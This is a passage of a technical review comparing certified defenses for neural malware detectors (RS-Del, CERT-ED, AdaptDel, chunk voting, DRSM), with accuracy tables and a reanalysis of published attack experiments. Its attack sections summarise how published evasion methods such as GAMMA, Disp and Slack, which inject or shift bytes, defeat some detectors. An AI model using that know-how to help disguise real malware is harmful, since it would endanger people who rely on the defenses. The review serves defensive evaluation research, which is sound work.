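RS-Del's formula gives the maximum certified radius at each deletion rate. How close real programs come to that maximum, and how much deletion reduces accuracy, depend on the base classifier. Huang and colleagues measured both quantities on the Sleipnir2 and VTFeed datasets.

### Accuracy and radius at each deletion rate

They split each collection at random, with about equal numbers of malicious and benign files in every part:

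| Collection | Training files | Validation files | Test files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | 41,716 | 13,904 | 13,904 |
| VTFeed | 222,653 | 27,831 | 27,832 |

A random split mixes older and newer programs in every part of the dataset, so these experiments do not measure how well the detector identifies malware that appears after training.

Huang and colleagues trained a separate MalConv network on randomly shortened files for each deletion rate. They used the test files to set the false alarm rate to 0.5%, which makes all the detectors, including the undefended one, look slightly better than they are.

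| Collection | Deletion rate | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – |
| Sleipnir2 | 90% | 97.1% | 6 bytes | 6 |
| Sleipnir2 | 95% | 97.8% | 13 bytes | 13 |
| Sleipnir2 | 97% | 97.4% | 22 bytes | 22 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 68 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 138 |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 692 |
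| VTFeed | none (MalConv) | 98.9% | – | – |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 22 |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 68 |

On Sleipnir2, deleting 99.5% of the bytes lowers accuracy by only 2.4 points, but nearly all of the loss is missed malware because the false alarm rate is fixed. MalConv misses 1.8% of the malicious test files, while RS-Del at this deletion rate misses 6.8%, almost four times as many.

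The drop in accuracy on VTFeed is much larger. Huang and colleagues put it at no more than 7%, but that holds only for the 97% deletion rate. At 99%, accuracy falls by 12 points. With false alarms at 0.5%, this means the detector misses about a quarter of the malware.

Sleipnir2's benign programs all come from one Windows installation and are easier to recognize, which is a more likely reason for the difference than file length. Huang and colleagues also report each radius as a share of the file size, which implies that the median file has about 250,000 bytes in Sleipnir2 and 550,000 in VTFeed. At a 99% deletion rate, the base classifier therefore sees about 2,500 bytes of a typical Sleipnir2 file and 5,500 of a typical VTFeed file, yet it does worse on VTFeed.

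File length may help explain the sharp drop at 99.9%, though. This rate leaves only about 250 bytes of the median Sleipnir2 file, half the width of one MalConv filter. The network was never trained on copies this short, because every training copy kept at least 500 bytes.

### Why the typical radius sits at the ceiling

Every median in the table is at or just below the ceiling, so the vote on a typical file is nearly unanimous. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives a radius of 137 bytes only if at most six of the 4,000 copies are classified differently from the label. A more confident base classifier could add at most one byte to this radius, so a substantial increase would require a higher deletion rate or a different voting threshold.

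These medians include files that the detector labels incorrectly. On VTFeed, the median radius is 68 bytes at a deletion rate where the detector misses about a quarter of the malware. Some of that malware may have a certificate for its incorrect benign label. Certified accuracy leaves out incorrectly labeled files.

Huang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the detector works with so few bytes. First, the 1,000 copies used to choose the label together contain most of the file. About 63% of the bytes appear in at least one copy at a 99.9% deletion rate, and about 99% do at a 99.5% rate. But this cannot explain the nearly unanimous votes, because the base classifier labels each copy without seeing the others.

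The second suggestion fits better. Some signals survive deletion, such as a pattern that occurs in many places. A copy with 5,000 surviving bytes also shows roughly how long the file was and how often each byte value occurred, though an attacker who can add large amounts of content can change both.

### 91% certified accuracy at 128 bytes

The paper's headline result is a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes, on Sleipnir2 with a deletion rate of 99.5%. RS-Del labels 96.5% of the test files correctly, and for 91% it also proves that no combination of up to 128 insertions, deletions and substitutions can change the label. Another 5.5% are labeled correctly but have a smaller certified radius or none. To reach 128 bytes, a file needs a lower confidence bound of at least 97.4% on its vote share.

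VTFeed has no matching result. The highest deletion rate tested on it was 99%, which limits the radius to 68 bytes, so certified accuracy at 128 bytes is zero. Raising the rate to 99.5% would make a 128-byte radius possible but would probably reduce accuracy further.

To put such radii in perspective, Huang and colleagues tested a commercial rule set for YARA, a widely used tool that checks files against hand-written patterns, on a sample of VTFeed files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes triggered the rule. An attacker who can change those bytes without breaking the program can evade the rule, and changing one byte may be enough.

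The comparison shows that 128 bytes is a meaningful amount of change for signature-based detection. It is weak evidence of how many bytes an attacker needs to fool a neural network, and the sampled files come from the collection on which RS-Del did not certify 128 bytes.

### A larger radius for malware

Huang and colleagues also varied the share of malicious votes needed for a malware verdict. They used Sleipnir2 with a deletion rate of 99.5% and kept the false alarm rate at 0.5%. The table gives the median radius in bytes, with the ceiling in brackets.

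| Malicious votes needed | Missed malware | Median radius, malware | Median radius, benign files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.8% | 137 (138) | 137 (138) |
| 10% | 6.8% | 455 (459) | 20 (21) |
| 5% | 6.6% | 578 (597) | 10 (10) |
| 1% | 7.1% | 582 (918) | 1 (2) |
| 0.5% | 6.9% | 506 (1,057) | 0 (0) |

Lowering the threshold as far as 5% increases the certified radius for malware by almost as much as the formula allows, and the detector misses no more malware than before. A threshold of 1% gives the largest median radius for malware, 582 bytes, but this is only four bytes more than at 5%, and the radius for benign files shrinks from ten bytes to one.

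The gains stop because the base classifier has to become so strict that it misses more copies of real malware. The median radii imply that a typical malware file gets about 99.5% malicious votes at the 5% threshold, 95.6% at 1% and 92.6% at 0.5%.

A radius of 578 bytes covers some attacks that a radius of 137 bytes does not. For example, the smallest new section in a file with the usual alignment takes 512 bytes. Its entry in the section table takes another 40, and the attacker must also change a few header fields, for a total of roughly 560 edits. At the 5% threshold, a typical malware file is certified against this attack. Adding a second section of the same size would exceed the radius.

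The tradeoff is a weak guarantee for benign programs. Someone trying to get a competitor's software flagged as malware would need to change only 11 bytes of a typical benign file to leave its certified range.

### Deleting whole instructions

On Sleipnir2, the version that deletes whole machine instructions performs much like the one that deletes bytes. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, its clean accuracy is 96.8% and its median radius is 137 elements. At 99.9%, its clean accuracy is 86.1%, 2.4 points higher than for the byte version, and its median radius is 689 elements.

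Huang and colleagues consider the instruction radius the stronger guarantee, but the difference may be small for a typical file. At 99.5% deletion, the median radius is 0.0589% of sequence length with instructions and 0.0555% with bytes, so grouping bytes into instructions seems to shorten the typical sequence by only about 6%. Most elements must still be single bytes from headers, data, padding or code that the disassembler did not recognize.

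### Five published attacks on RS-Del and MalConv

Certificates describe the worst case, so Huang and colleagues also attacked the detector with five published methods. They used 500 malicious files from Sleipnir2 and 100 from VTFeed, attacked each file five times, and counted an attack as successful if any attempt made the detector label the file benign.

Disp moves code elsewhere and adds a jump to it. Slack overwrites slack space and the overlay. HDOS changes unused bytes in the DOS header, and HField changes header fields that do not affect the program. GAMMA adds sections copied from benign programs. Disp appears twice in the table because Huang and colleagues ran it both with access to the network's gradients and with only queries.

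| Attack | Median edit distance | Sleipnir2: MalConv | Sleipnir2: RS-Del | VTFeed: MalConv | VTFeed: RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disp, gradients | 17.2 KB | 73.8% | 56.7% | 94.1% | 74.5% |
| Disp, queries only | 17.2 KB | 0.8% | 0% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Slack, gradients | 34.7 KB | 57.9% | 85.3% | 96.0% | 43.9% |
| HDOS | 58 bytes | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HField | 17 bytes | 0.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
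| GAMMA | 2.10 MB | 99.2% | 54.1% | 76.2% | 100% |

The gradient-based attacks needed two changes to work on RS-Del. MalConv first turns each byte into eight numbers, and the modified attacks delete these groups of numbers instead of the bytes, which gives the same result. They also average the network's scores over the copies instead of counting votes, because a vote count has no useful gradient.

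RS-Del did at least as well as MalConv except against Slack on Sleipnir2 and GAMMA on VTFeed. Its clearest gain was against Disp with gradients, whose success rate fell by 17 percentage points on Sleipnir2 and 20 on VTFeed. The attack still succeeded on more than half of the files in each collection.

The two header attacks are a weak test of RS-Del, since they almost never fooled undefended MalConv either. Huang and colleagues note that such small edits tend to fall within RS-Del's certificates. This is true at a deletion rate of 99.5%, but the detector they attacked used a rate of 97%, which limits its radius to 22 bytes. HField's median edit of 17 bytes is within that limit, but HDOS's is 58 bytes. The other attacks make edits far larger than any radius Huang and colleagues measured. To certify 17.2 KB with a threshold of one half, RS-Del would have to reduce a 250,000-byte program to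 about ten bytes.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether files built to fool MalConv would fool RS-Del. The success rate was at most 0.4% for Disp and 2.9% for Slack, so an attacker needs to target RS-Del directly for those methods to work.

GAMMA was the exception. The files it built against MalConv fooled RS-Del 99.6% of the time on Sleipnir2 and 100% on VTFeed. When GAMMA targeted RS-Del directly, it succeeded only 54.1% of the time on Sleipnir2. That lower figure reflects a less effective search and should not count as protection, because an attacker could build the files against MalConv instead.

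According to Huang and colleagues, Slack and GAMMA may change so much of the file that the malicious content is obscured, much as spammers once added innocent words to get past filters. The file sizes support this explanation for GAMMA. If an attacker appends 2.1 MB to a 250,000-byte program and the detector reads the first 2 MB, about 88% of the bytes in each shortened copy come from the appended data.

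### CERT-ED: deleting words from text

Huang and colleagues later extended RS-Del to text. *CERT-ED* deletes whole words, uses the language model RoBERTa as its base classifier, and allows more than two labels. If μ₁ is a lower bound on the winning label's share of the vote and μ₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's, the certified radius is

r = ⌊log((2 + μ₂ − μ₁) / 2) / log p_del⌋.

With only two labels, μ₂ is 1 − μ₁ and the formula reduces to RS-Del's. The extension could matter if a detector had to identify the malware family as well as classify the file as malicious.

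The experiments covered news topics, film reviews, spam and two collections of unreliable or satirical news, but no executables. At a deletion rate of 90%, the largest possible certified radius is six words. The median radius was six for spam and for unreliable news, but only two for film reviews, where clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. One word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, so many shortened copies get the wrong label. The base classifier's confidence therefore limits the radius for reviews, whereas the deletion rate limits it for Sleipnir2.

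*CERT-ED* also compares deletion with RanMASK, which masks random words. Deletion had higher clean accuracy on the four datasets with longer texts. On short news items, which average 38 words, masking was more accurate at the same rate, perhaps because a masked text still shows its length and the position of each remaining word.

### AdaptDel: a deletion rate that grows with length

RS-Del and CERT-ED delete the same share of every input. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues raise the deletion rate for longer inputs, which can lose a larger share of their words and still be classified correctly. In their experiments, the rate for an input x is

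ψ(x) = max(p_min, 1 − k / |x|),

where |x| is the length, p_min is a minimum rate and k is about the number of words that the minimum rate would leave in a text of average length.

Film reviews average 231 words, so a minimum rate of 90% gives a k of 23. Reviews of average length or less lose 90% of their words, while a 1,000-word review loses 97.7% and keeps 23 words on average. This raises the longer review's best possible radius from 6 words, at a 90% rate, to about 29.

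RS-Del's proof assumes a fixed deletion rate, so it doesn't work when inserting or deleting words changes the rate as well as the text. The proof pairs copies of the original and changed files that are identical after deletion. With a fixed rate, every pair has the same ratio of probabilities, so it doesn't matter which copies the classifier gives the winning label, but with a variable rate the ratio depends on how many elements survive.

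Suppose the rule keeps ten elements on average and the attacker lengthens a sequence from 1,000 to 1,050 elements. The deletion rate rises from 99% to about 99.05%. Each surviving element multiplies the ratio by 0.952, so the ratio for a copy with 20 survivors is 61% of the ratio for a copy with ten. The worst base classifier would vote for the winning label on the longer copies, which become relatively rare after the change.

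The knapsack calculation in the new proof finds this worst case by filling the winning label's share of the vote with the least favorable copy lengths first. The radius no longer has a simple formula, so the procedure tries every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions at one radius after another until the guarantee fails.

A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. The table shows the mean certified radius in words, with clean accuracy in brackets:

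| Texts | Fixed rate of 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 0.75 (58.6%) | 0.99 (57.0%) | 0.77 (56.2%) |
| IMDB film reviews | 2.35 (88.3%) | 2.86 (88.0%) | 2.77 (88.1%) |
| SpamAssassin emails | 5.03 (97.8%) | 6.25 (97.7%) | 12.35 (96.9%) |
| LUN news articles | 4.94 (98.2%) | 5.65 (97.9%) | 10.69 (95.1%) |

Huang and colleagues summarize the gain as more than 50% on average, but it varies widely. AdaptDel raises the mean radius by 14 to 32%. AdaptDel+ more than doubles it for emails and news articles but adds little for reviews. Against existing attacks on text, AdaptDel did about as well as the fixed rate, so the larger certificates did not clearly help in practice.

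### What a variable rate would mean for executables

AdaptDel has not been tried on executables either, although their lengths vary far more than those of reviews or emails. A fixed deletion rate may leave too little of a short program to classify, while a long program could perhaps still be classified after losing many more bytes, which would allow a larger certified radius.

Suppose a detector keeps 1,250 bytes of every program longer than 250,000 bytes, which is how many RS-Del leaves of the median Sleipnir2 file at a 99.5% deletion rate. A program that fills the 2 MB input would then have a deletion rate of 99.94% and a radius ceiling of about 1,160 bytes. Huang and colleagues do not break down their malware results by file length, so it is an open question whether a network can recognize malware from 1,250 bytes out of two million.

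A variable deletion rate could also help an attacker who adds a lot of content. At a fixed rate of 99.5%, each copy of a 250,000-byte program keeps about 1,250 of its original bytes, even if the attacker appends enough to fill the 2 MB input. Under the variable rule, each copy of the padded file would also have about 1,250 bytes, but only about 150 would come from the original program. The certificate accounts for this effect within its radius, but payloads like GAMMA's are far larger than that radius.

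## The schemes attacked on the same set of malware

The attack tests on DRSM and RS-Del used different malware and search methods, so their success rates are not directly comparable. Gibert and colleagues attacked masking, deletion and chunk voting on the same 500 malicious programs from BODMAS.

### Twelve detectors and one genetic search

The comparison used three networks: MalConv, MalConvGCT and AvastConv. AvastConv has four convolutional layers with narrow filters and averages over all positions, whereas MalConv takes the maximum. Each network had four versions: one undefended, one with random masking, one with random deletion, and one with chunk voting and aligned sections. The masking and deletion versions voted over 20 copies of each file. The chunks were 512 bytes long for MalConv, 2,048 for MalConvGCT and 1,024 for AvastConv.

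The attacker sees a detector's score but not its internals. A genetic algorithm keeps ten candidate payloads, changes some of their bytes at random, and favors the candidates that lower the score. It runs for at most 50 steps, so it tries up to about 500 versions of each file.

The attacks differ in where they put the new bytes:

- padding and slack: 5,000 or 10,000 bytes, in slack space and after the end of the file;
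- header shift: 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 bytes between the headers and the first section;
- added sections (GAMMA): ten new sections filled with content from benign programs;
- code caves: extra space at the ends of existing sections;
- all combined: a 4,096-byte header shift, code caves, five new benign sections and 10,000 appended bytes.

Gibert and colleagues meant to limit GAMMA's added content to "twice the size" of the original. Their formula for each section's limit divides the number of sections by the file size, which gives less than one byte. They probably meant to divide the file size by the number of sections, which would let the attacker add as much content as the original file contains.

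### Results with MalConv

The table shows the percentage of the 500 files that each version still labeled malicious. The last column gives the certified accuracy of chunk voting for the same attack.

| Attack | Undefended | Masking | Deletion | Chunk voting | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.8 | – |
| Padding and slack, 5,000 bytes | 87.4 | 90.4 | 82.6 | 96.2 | 95.8 |
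| Padding and slack, 10,000 bytes | 85.0 | 90.0 | 73.8 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Header shift, 1,024 bytes | 42.0 | 75.0 | 86.6 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Header shift, 2,048 bytes | 35.6 | 59.2 | 80.8 | 96.8 | 96.6 |
| Header shift, 4,096 bytes | 35.6 | 49.2 | 77.2 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Added sections | 26.2 | 24.2 | 91.8 | 96.2 | 93.4 |
| Code caves | 22.2 | 25.2 | 68.6 | 96.0 | 90.4 |
| All combined | 33.0 | 25.0 | 66.0 | 85.2 | 81.6 |

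Chunk voting did best under every attack. It lost 11.6 points under the combined attack, compared with 31.8 for deletion, 61.2 for the undefended network and 72.6 for masking.

The other two defenses had mixed results. Deletion worked well against added sections but did worse than no defense against 10,000 bytes of padding and slack. Masking helped against small header shifts but hardly helped against code caves, and it did worse than the undefended network in two of the attacks.

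The undefended network did better against the combined attack than against code caves alone, even though the combined attack includes code caves. An attacker with more options should do at least as well, so the search probably reached its step limit before it could use the extra bytes well. Gibert and colleagues acknowledge that their genetic search optimizes padding less effectively than gradients do. In the tests on DRSM, a gradient attack that appended 10 KB got 82.5% of files past an undefended MalConv. Here, 85% of the files were still detected after a change of about that size.

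### Where chunk voting lost its lead

Results for the other two networks are less one-sided:

| Network and attack | Undefended | Masking | Deletion | Chunk voting | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConvGCT, none | 95.0 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 97.0 | – |
| MalConvGCT, padding and slack, 10,000 bytes | 70.2 | 96.0 | 68.8 | 96.2 | 94.4 |
| MalConvGCT, added sections | 93.8 | 97.0 | 96.8 | 93.0 | 84.4 |
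| MalConvGCT, code caves | 62.6 | 82.4 | 58.0 | 95.4 | 84.0 |
| MalConvGCT, all combined | 81.0 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 83.0 | 69.6 |
| AvastConv, none | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 94.2 | – |
| AvastConv, padding and slack, 10,000 bytes | 93.6 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 93.0 | 92.8 |
| AvastConv, code caves | 20.6 | 40.0 | 36.8 | 93.0 | 86.2 |
| AvastConv, all combined | 31.2 | 33.4 | 29.2 | 79.2 | 73.0 |

MalConvGCT with chunk voting came last of the four versions against added sections, 0.8 points behind the undefended network. Gibert and colleagues attribute this to its 2,048-byte chunks, because an attacker has fewer votes to win when chunks are large. With 512-byte chunks, certified accuracy rose from 84.4% to 92.0%, and accuracy rose to 94.6%, just above the undefended network but still below masking and deletion.

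AvastConv with chunk voting also trailed its undefended version against padding and slack, by 2.8 points at 5,000 bytes and 0.6 at 10,000. Gibert and colleagues write that the certified accuracy of chunk voting beats the undefended networks in this attack, but this is true only for MalConv and MalConvGCT. AvastConv with chunk voting trailed mostly because it started lower, since it lost only about one point to the attack.

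With 500 files, one percentage point is five files, so differences of a point or two could be chance. The large gaps are in the content-injection attacks on MalConv and AvastConv. MalConvGCT resisted most of these attacks fairly well without any defense, so the gain from chunk voting depends partly on how weak the undefended network was.

### Unequal false alarm rates

Every file in the attack test is malware, so a detector that labels more files malicious has an advantage. Undefended MalConv correctly labeled 96.96% of the full test set but only 94.2% of the 500 malware files used in the attack test. Chunk voting correctly labeled 96.06% of the full set and 96.8% of the malware files. If about half the full test set is malware and the 500 files are typical, chunk voting flags nearly 5% of benign programs and undefended MalConv less than 1%. Sampling error could move either estimate by a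 percentage point or two. Gibert and Manya also measured false alarm rates above 2.5% for chunk voting on EMBER files.

The RS-Del experiments avoided this problem by setting every detector to the same false alarm rate of 0.5%. Doing the same here would have meant making the chunk-voting detector flag fewer files, so it would have missed more malware both before and after the attacks. This would probably not reverse the 74-point lead against code caves, but it could easily reverse the two-point lead that MalConvGCT with chunk voting has against the combined attack.

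### Was 3% of each file deleted or kept?

Gibert and colleagues report that the masking version hid each byte with 20% probability and the deletion version removed each byte with 3% probability, "as in their original papers". The 20% figure matches the earlier masking defense, but the 3% figure does not match RS-Del. In the first version of the RS-Del paper, *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, Huang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) tested deletion rates of 90% to 99.9%. For the attack tests in the final version, Huang and colleagues used 97%, which keeps 3% of the bytes. Gibert and colleagues may therefore have confused the share removed with the share kept, either in the text alone or in the experiment itself.

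Gibert and Manya later ran RS-Del for their own comparison and give its deletion rate as 97%, with 100 copies per file. This supports the view that the text contains a slip.

Clean accuracy also suggests that the 2024 experiment deleted only 3%. Deletion there raised MalConv's accuracy on the full test set from 96.96% to 98.09%. At a 97% rate, RS-Del lowered accuracy on both Sleipnir2 and VTFeed, and in Gibert and Manya's comparison it lowered the F1 score from 0.9855 to 0.9632. The datasets differ, so this evidence is only suggestive.

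The other clue to the deletion rate is the running time, which the appendix lists without repeating the rate. On a CPU, labeling a file from 20 shortened copies took 0.274 seconds with MalConv and 1.327 seconds with MalConvGCT. Making the copies should take equally long for both networks, so it accounts for at most 0.274 seconds. Processing the 20 copies with MalConvGCT therefore took at least 1.05 seconds, or 0.053 seconds each. An undefended MalConvGCT takes 0.058 seconds for a whole file. The copies took almost as long as complete files, which fits a deletion rate of 3% but not 97%.

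Code that pads the shortened copies back to full length would produce the same times, so the times aren't proof either. The literal reading seems more likely. Gibert and colleagues planned to release their code after the paper was accepted, and its settings would show which reading is correct.

### What the deletion results measure

If the rate was 3%, a changed byte survives in 97% of the copies, so the certified radius is zero for every file, as it is for masking at 20%. In that case, chunk voting was the only defense in the comparison with a usable certificate.

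At a deletion rate of 97%, the certified radius could be at most 22 bytes. With 20 copies it could be at most 14 bytes, because the lower confidence bound on the vote share is 86% even if all 20 agree. The smallest payload in the comparison was 1,024 bytes. Even RS-Del's highest published deletion rate limits the radius to 692 bytes under a majority vote, so none of these attacks could have tested its guarantee.

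A detector that receives 97% of the file in every copy is close to an ordinary network trained on slightly noisy data. Its 66.0% in the combined attack therefore does not show how RS-Del would perform at the deletion rates Huang and colleagues designed it for.

The number of copies matters too. Gibert and colleagues reduced it from 100 to 20 because performance on unattacked files barely changed. But the votes on those files are usually lopsided, and the votes on attacked files may be closer. If 60% of all possible copies of an attacked file would be labeled malicious, a sample of 20 has a benign majority about 13% of the time. With the 1,000 copies that Huang and colleagues use for prediction, this would almost never happen.

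Gibert and Manya's comparison gives some idea of how deletion performs at the higher rate. Chunk voting detected more of the attacked files than deletion did when the payload was 10% or 20% of the file, so chunk voting's advantage against small payloads does not seem to depend on the questionable rate. When the payload was 100% of the file, chunk voting detected almost nothing. Gibert and Manya's version of chunk voting divided each file into 5 to 50 chunks, far fewer than 512-byte chunks would give for most programs.

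The paper attributes RS-Del's weakness to a lack of features for recognizing malware in the 3% of bytes that survive deletion. That is hard to reconcile with RS-Del's F1 score of 0.9632 on unmodified files, also from 3% of the bytes. Dilution is a more plausible cause, since a payload as large as the program makes up about half of the bytes left in each copy.

### A search that did not target the vote

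The genetic search queried each complete detector, including its voting rule, but the attacks were not designed to exploit that rule. Most payloads added too few chunks to outvote those of the original program. At z = 512, appending 10,000 bytes to a 300 KB program adds only 20 chunks to the original 600.

GAMMA could have added enough content to threaten the majority vote, but it apparently seldom did. Chunk voting with MalConv was certified on 93.4% of the files in this attack, and no file can receive a certificate against a payload as large as itself, so the added content must have been smaller than the program for at least those files. This fits GAMMA's design, which searches for the smallest amount of benign content that evades detection. An attacker trying to win the vote would instead add as much as possible. Payloads of that kind defeated chunk voting in Gibert and colleagues' separate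 test and in *EXE-Bench*.

The score may also have given the search little guidance. Gibert and colleagues define a file's probability of being malicious as the share of its chunks labeled malicious. If the search used this score, making a chunk look slightly more benign did not change the score until the chunk's label flipped.

Attacks on masking and deletion face a different difficulty, because the same file's score changes randomly from one query to the next. The search may therefore keep a payload that scored well only by chance. On Sleipnir2, GAMMA evaded RS-Del more often with files built against the undefended network than with files built against RS-Del itself. Gibert and colleagues attacked each detector directly, so masking and deletion may be weaker than the figures they report suggest.

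### Attack accuracy as an upper limit

Worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, provided that the certificate is sound, and at most the accuracy under attack, because a better search might find evasions that this one missed.

For MalConv with chunk voting, the certificate and the combined attack put the worst-case detection rate between 81.6% and 85.2%. A perfect search over payloads of the same sizes and in the same places could therefore evade detection on at most 18 more of the 500 files. For MalConvGCT the range is 69.6% to 83.0%, a difference of 67 files. Deletion has no certificate at these sizes, so its worst-case rate could be anywhere from zero to 66.0%.

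The certified results also depend on how many separate places the attacker modifies. At z = 512, the 4,096-byte header shift requires a margin of 9 votes, and the 10,000 appended bytes require another 21. A 300 KB program with 600 chunks therefore needs a vote of at least 315 to 285 to withstand these two changes, and the new sections and code caves increase the required margin further.

An attack disproves a certificate if it changes the label of a certified file without exceeding the stated size. Accuracy under attack was at least as high as certified accuracy in every test, so the averages show no sign of such a failure, but they are weak evidence that the theorem is correct. The votes missing from Theorem 2 matter only for files close to the required margin, and only if the attacker can flip nearly every chunk within reach. A search limited to 500 candidates would probably not find such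 a case.

Two figures for MalConvGCT against padding and slack suggest a problem with the calculation. A larger payload always requires a larger margin, so certified accuracy cannot rise with payload size if the original files and the rule stay the same. Yet it rises from 94.2% at 5,000 bytes to 94.4% at 10,000, a difference of one file.

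## What each scheme guarantees for the same file

Each scheme measures attacks in its own unit: a percentage of the file, a number of chunks or a number of single-byte edits. Their certified accuracies therefore don't show which detector would protect a given program against a given change. Computing every certificate for the same program makes them comparable.

### A malicious program of 300,000 bytes

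Suppose the program has 1,024 bytes of headers, sections that start and end at multiples of 512 bytes, and a short overlay. A chunk-voting detector with z = 512 cuts the file every 512 bytes without reading the section table. This produces 586 chunks, the last only 480 bytes long. The detector labels 527 chunks malicious and 59 benign, a vote margin of 468.

Votes this lopsided are common. MalConv with z = 512 certified 62.49% of the BODMAS test files against a patch covering 40% of the file's length, which requires a margin of about this size.

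Since a changed chunk can lower the margin by two and an added one by one, the verdict holds as long as

2t + a ≤ 468,

where t is the number of existing chunks that change and a is the number of new ones. This gives a limit for each kind of attack:

- A patch can change up to 234 chunks. It may start and end partway through a chunk, so the formula for D allows 119,296 bytes, or about 40% of the file.
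- Appended bytes first fill the 32 free bytes of the last chunk, so t is 1. The margin then allows 466 new chunks, for a total of 238,624 bytes.
- A new section also changes the section table and the section count. If these changes affect both header chunks, t is 2 and the section can have 464 chunks, or 237,568 bytes.

Gibert and colleagues' Theorem 2 would allow 239,104 bytes in the last two cases, slightly more than this vote can withstand.

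RS-Del with a deletion rate of 99.5% certifies at most 138 edits for the same program. The chunk votes don't show how RS-Del's network would vote. If it also labeled 90% of the copies malicious, the radius would be about 100. But the median radius on Sleipnir2 was 137, so it is fair to assume a value near the maximum.

Random masking at the same rate leaves 1,500 of the 300,000 bytes visible in each copy. Its certificate also covers at most 138 bytes, but only overwritten ones.

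DRSM's certificate depends on how it treats padding, which Saha and colleagues do not explain. In DRSM-24, the program's bytes fall in four of the 24 chunks, and the other 20 contain only zeros. If those 20 abstain and the other four all vote malicious, DRSM-24 certifies the file against a patch of up to about 87,000 bytes. The result would be the same if the 20 split evenly between malicious and benign.

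If all 20 vote the same way, they decide the label of every program of this length, and a certificate would be worthless.

Lee (2025), in *Extending Image-Based Techniques for Certifiably Robust Defense of Malware Classifiers*, tried to fix DRSM's weakness on short files. The modified version, DRSM2, makes better use of the base classifiers when the input is small. Its clean and certified accuracy are both higher than DRSM's. A second model, PCM, adapts an image defense in which the network processes a large part of the input at once. It certifies some files against changes too large for DRSM2.

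### The same vote also covers scattered bytes

Chunk voting also gives a guarantee against an attacker who changes single bytes all over the file, although its published results describe patches and added content. Each byte belongs to only one chunk, so r overwritten bytes can change at most r votes, wherever they are. The program's margin of 468 votes therefore certifies it against any 234 overwritten bytes. In the worst case, each byte flips a different chunk's vote and the result is a 293 to 293 tie, which still counts as malware.

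This is 96 bytes more than RS-Del can certify with a majority vote, and the guarantee is deterministic. Gibert and colleagues' formula for several patches would limit the certificate to 117 bytes, half its actual size, because it counts two chunks for every patch. A single byte cannot cross a chunk boundary, so only one chunk needs to be counted.

RS-Del's best-known result is a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 edits on Sleipnir2. No paper reports chunk voting's certified accuracy for 128 scattered bytes, but its patch results give an idea of it. In a 300,000-byte file, 128 scattered bytes require the same margin as a patch covering about 22% of the file. On BODMAS, chunk voting certified 88.21% of the test files against a 20% patch and 85.15% against a 25% patch. Sleipnir2 and BODMAS are different collections, and RS-Del's 91% also covers insertions and deletions, but the two schemes' certified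 accuracies seem fairly close for overwritten bytes in a file of this length.

### Short files favor RS-Del

Chunk voting's guarantee is smaller for smaller files. A 20,000-byte program has 40 chunks. If 36 vote malicious and 4 benign, the same 90% majority as before, the margin is 32 votes. The detector then certifies against changes to only 16 scattered bytes or one patch of 7,680 bytes, while RS-Del can still certify up to 138 edits.

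With a 90% majority, chunk voting needs a file of at least 345 chunks, or about 177,000 bytes, to certify as many scattered bytes as RS-Del's maximum. For a 2 MB file with the same majority, it would certify more than 1,600.

However, RS-Del may not reach its ceiling on short files. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, a copy of a 20,000-byte program contains only about 100 bytes. Huang and colleagues do report certified radii of up to 9% of the file size, but with a ceiling of 138 bytes, only files of roughly 1,600 bytes or less can reach that percentage. Copies of such files contain about eight bytes on average, so a nearly unanimous vote may show little more than which label the network gives to very short inputs.

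### One inserted byte

If an attacker inserts one byte into the 300,000-byte file, every chunk from that point on changes. The certificate covers up to 234 changed chunks, so it does not cover an insertion in the first 60% of the file. For RS-Del, the same insertion counts as one of the 138 edits its certificate covers.

Padding each section to a whole number of chunks limits the shift to one section, but a single section can fill more than 234 chunks. The padding also doesn't protect a long overlay. If 200,000 of the program's 300,000 bytes were an overlay, inserting a byte at its start would shift about 390 chunks. The program would still work as long as it never read its overlay.

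In most other places, inserting a single byte would break the program. Content injected ahead of a section normally comes in whole 512-byte blocks, and chunk voting can certify the file against these. RS-Del with a majority vote cannot, because 512 insertions are more than it can certify. Its advantage on insertions therefore applies mainly to small shifts within a section or an overlay.

### The guarantees side by side

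The table uses the 300,000-byte program and assumes a majority vote. Masking and RS-Del both hide 99.5% of the bytes.

| | Chunk voting, z = 512 | DRSM-24 | Random masking | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | Overwritten bytes anywhere, appended bytes, and injected blocks that leave the old chunks intact | Overwritten and appended bytes | Overwritten bytes anywhere | Any mixture of insertions, deletions and overwritten bytes |
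| Unit of size | Chunks changed or added | Chunks changed | Bytes | Single-byte edits |
| Guarantee for the program | 234 scattered bytes, a patch of 119,296 bytes, or 238,624 appended bytes | Unknown; a patch of about 87,000 bytes if padding abstains and all four other chunks agree | At most 138 bytes | At most 138 edits |
| Effect of file length | Grows with the file | Short files leave most chunks empty | Almost none | None in the formula |
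| Type of proof | Deterministic | Deterministic | Probabilistic | Probabilistic |
| Needs to parse the file | Not with 512-byte chunks and the usual alignment; larger chunks need the section table to cover injected content | No | No | No, unless it deletes whole instructions |

The guarantee of 234 scattered bytes holds only because this detector cuts the file at fixed positions, so edits to the section table cannot move the chunk boundaries.

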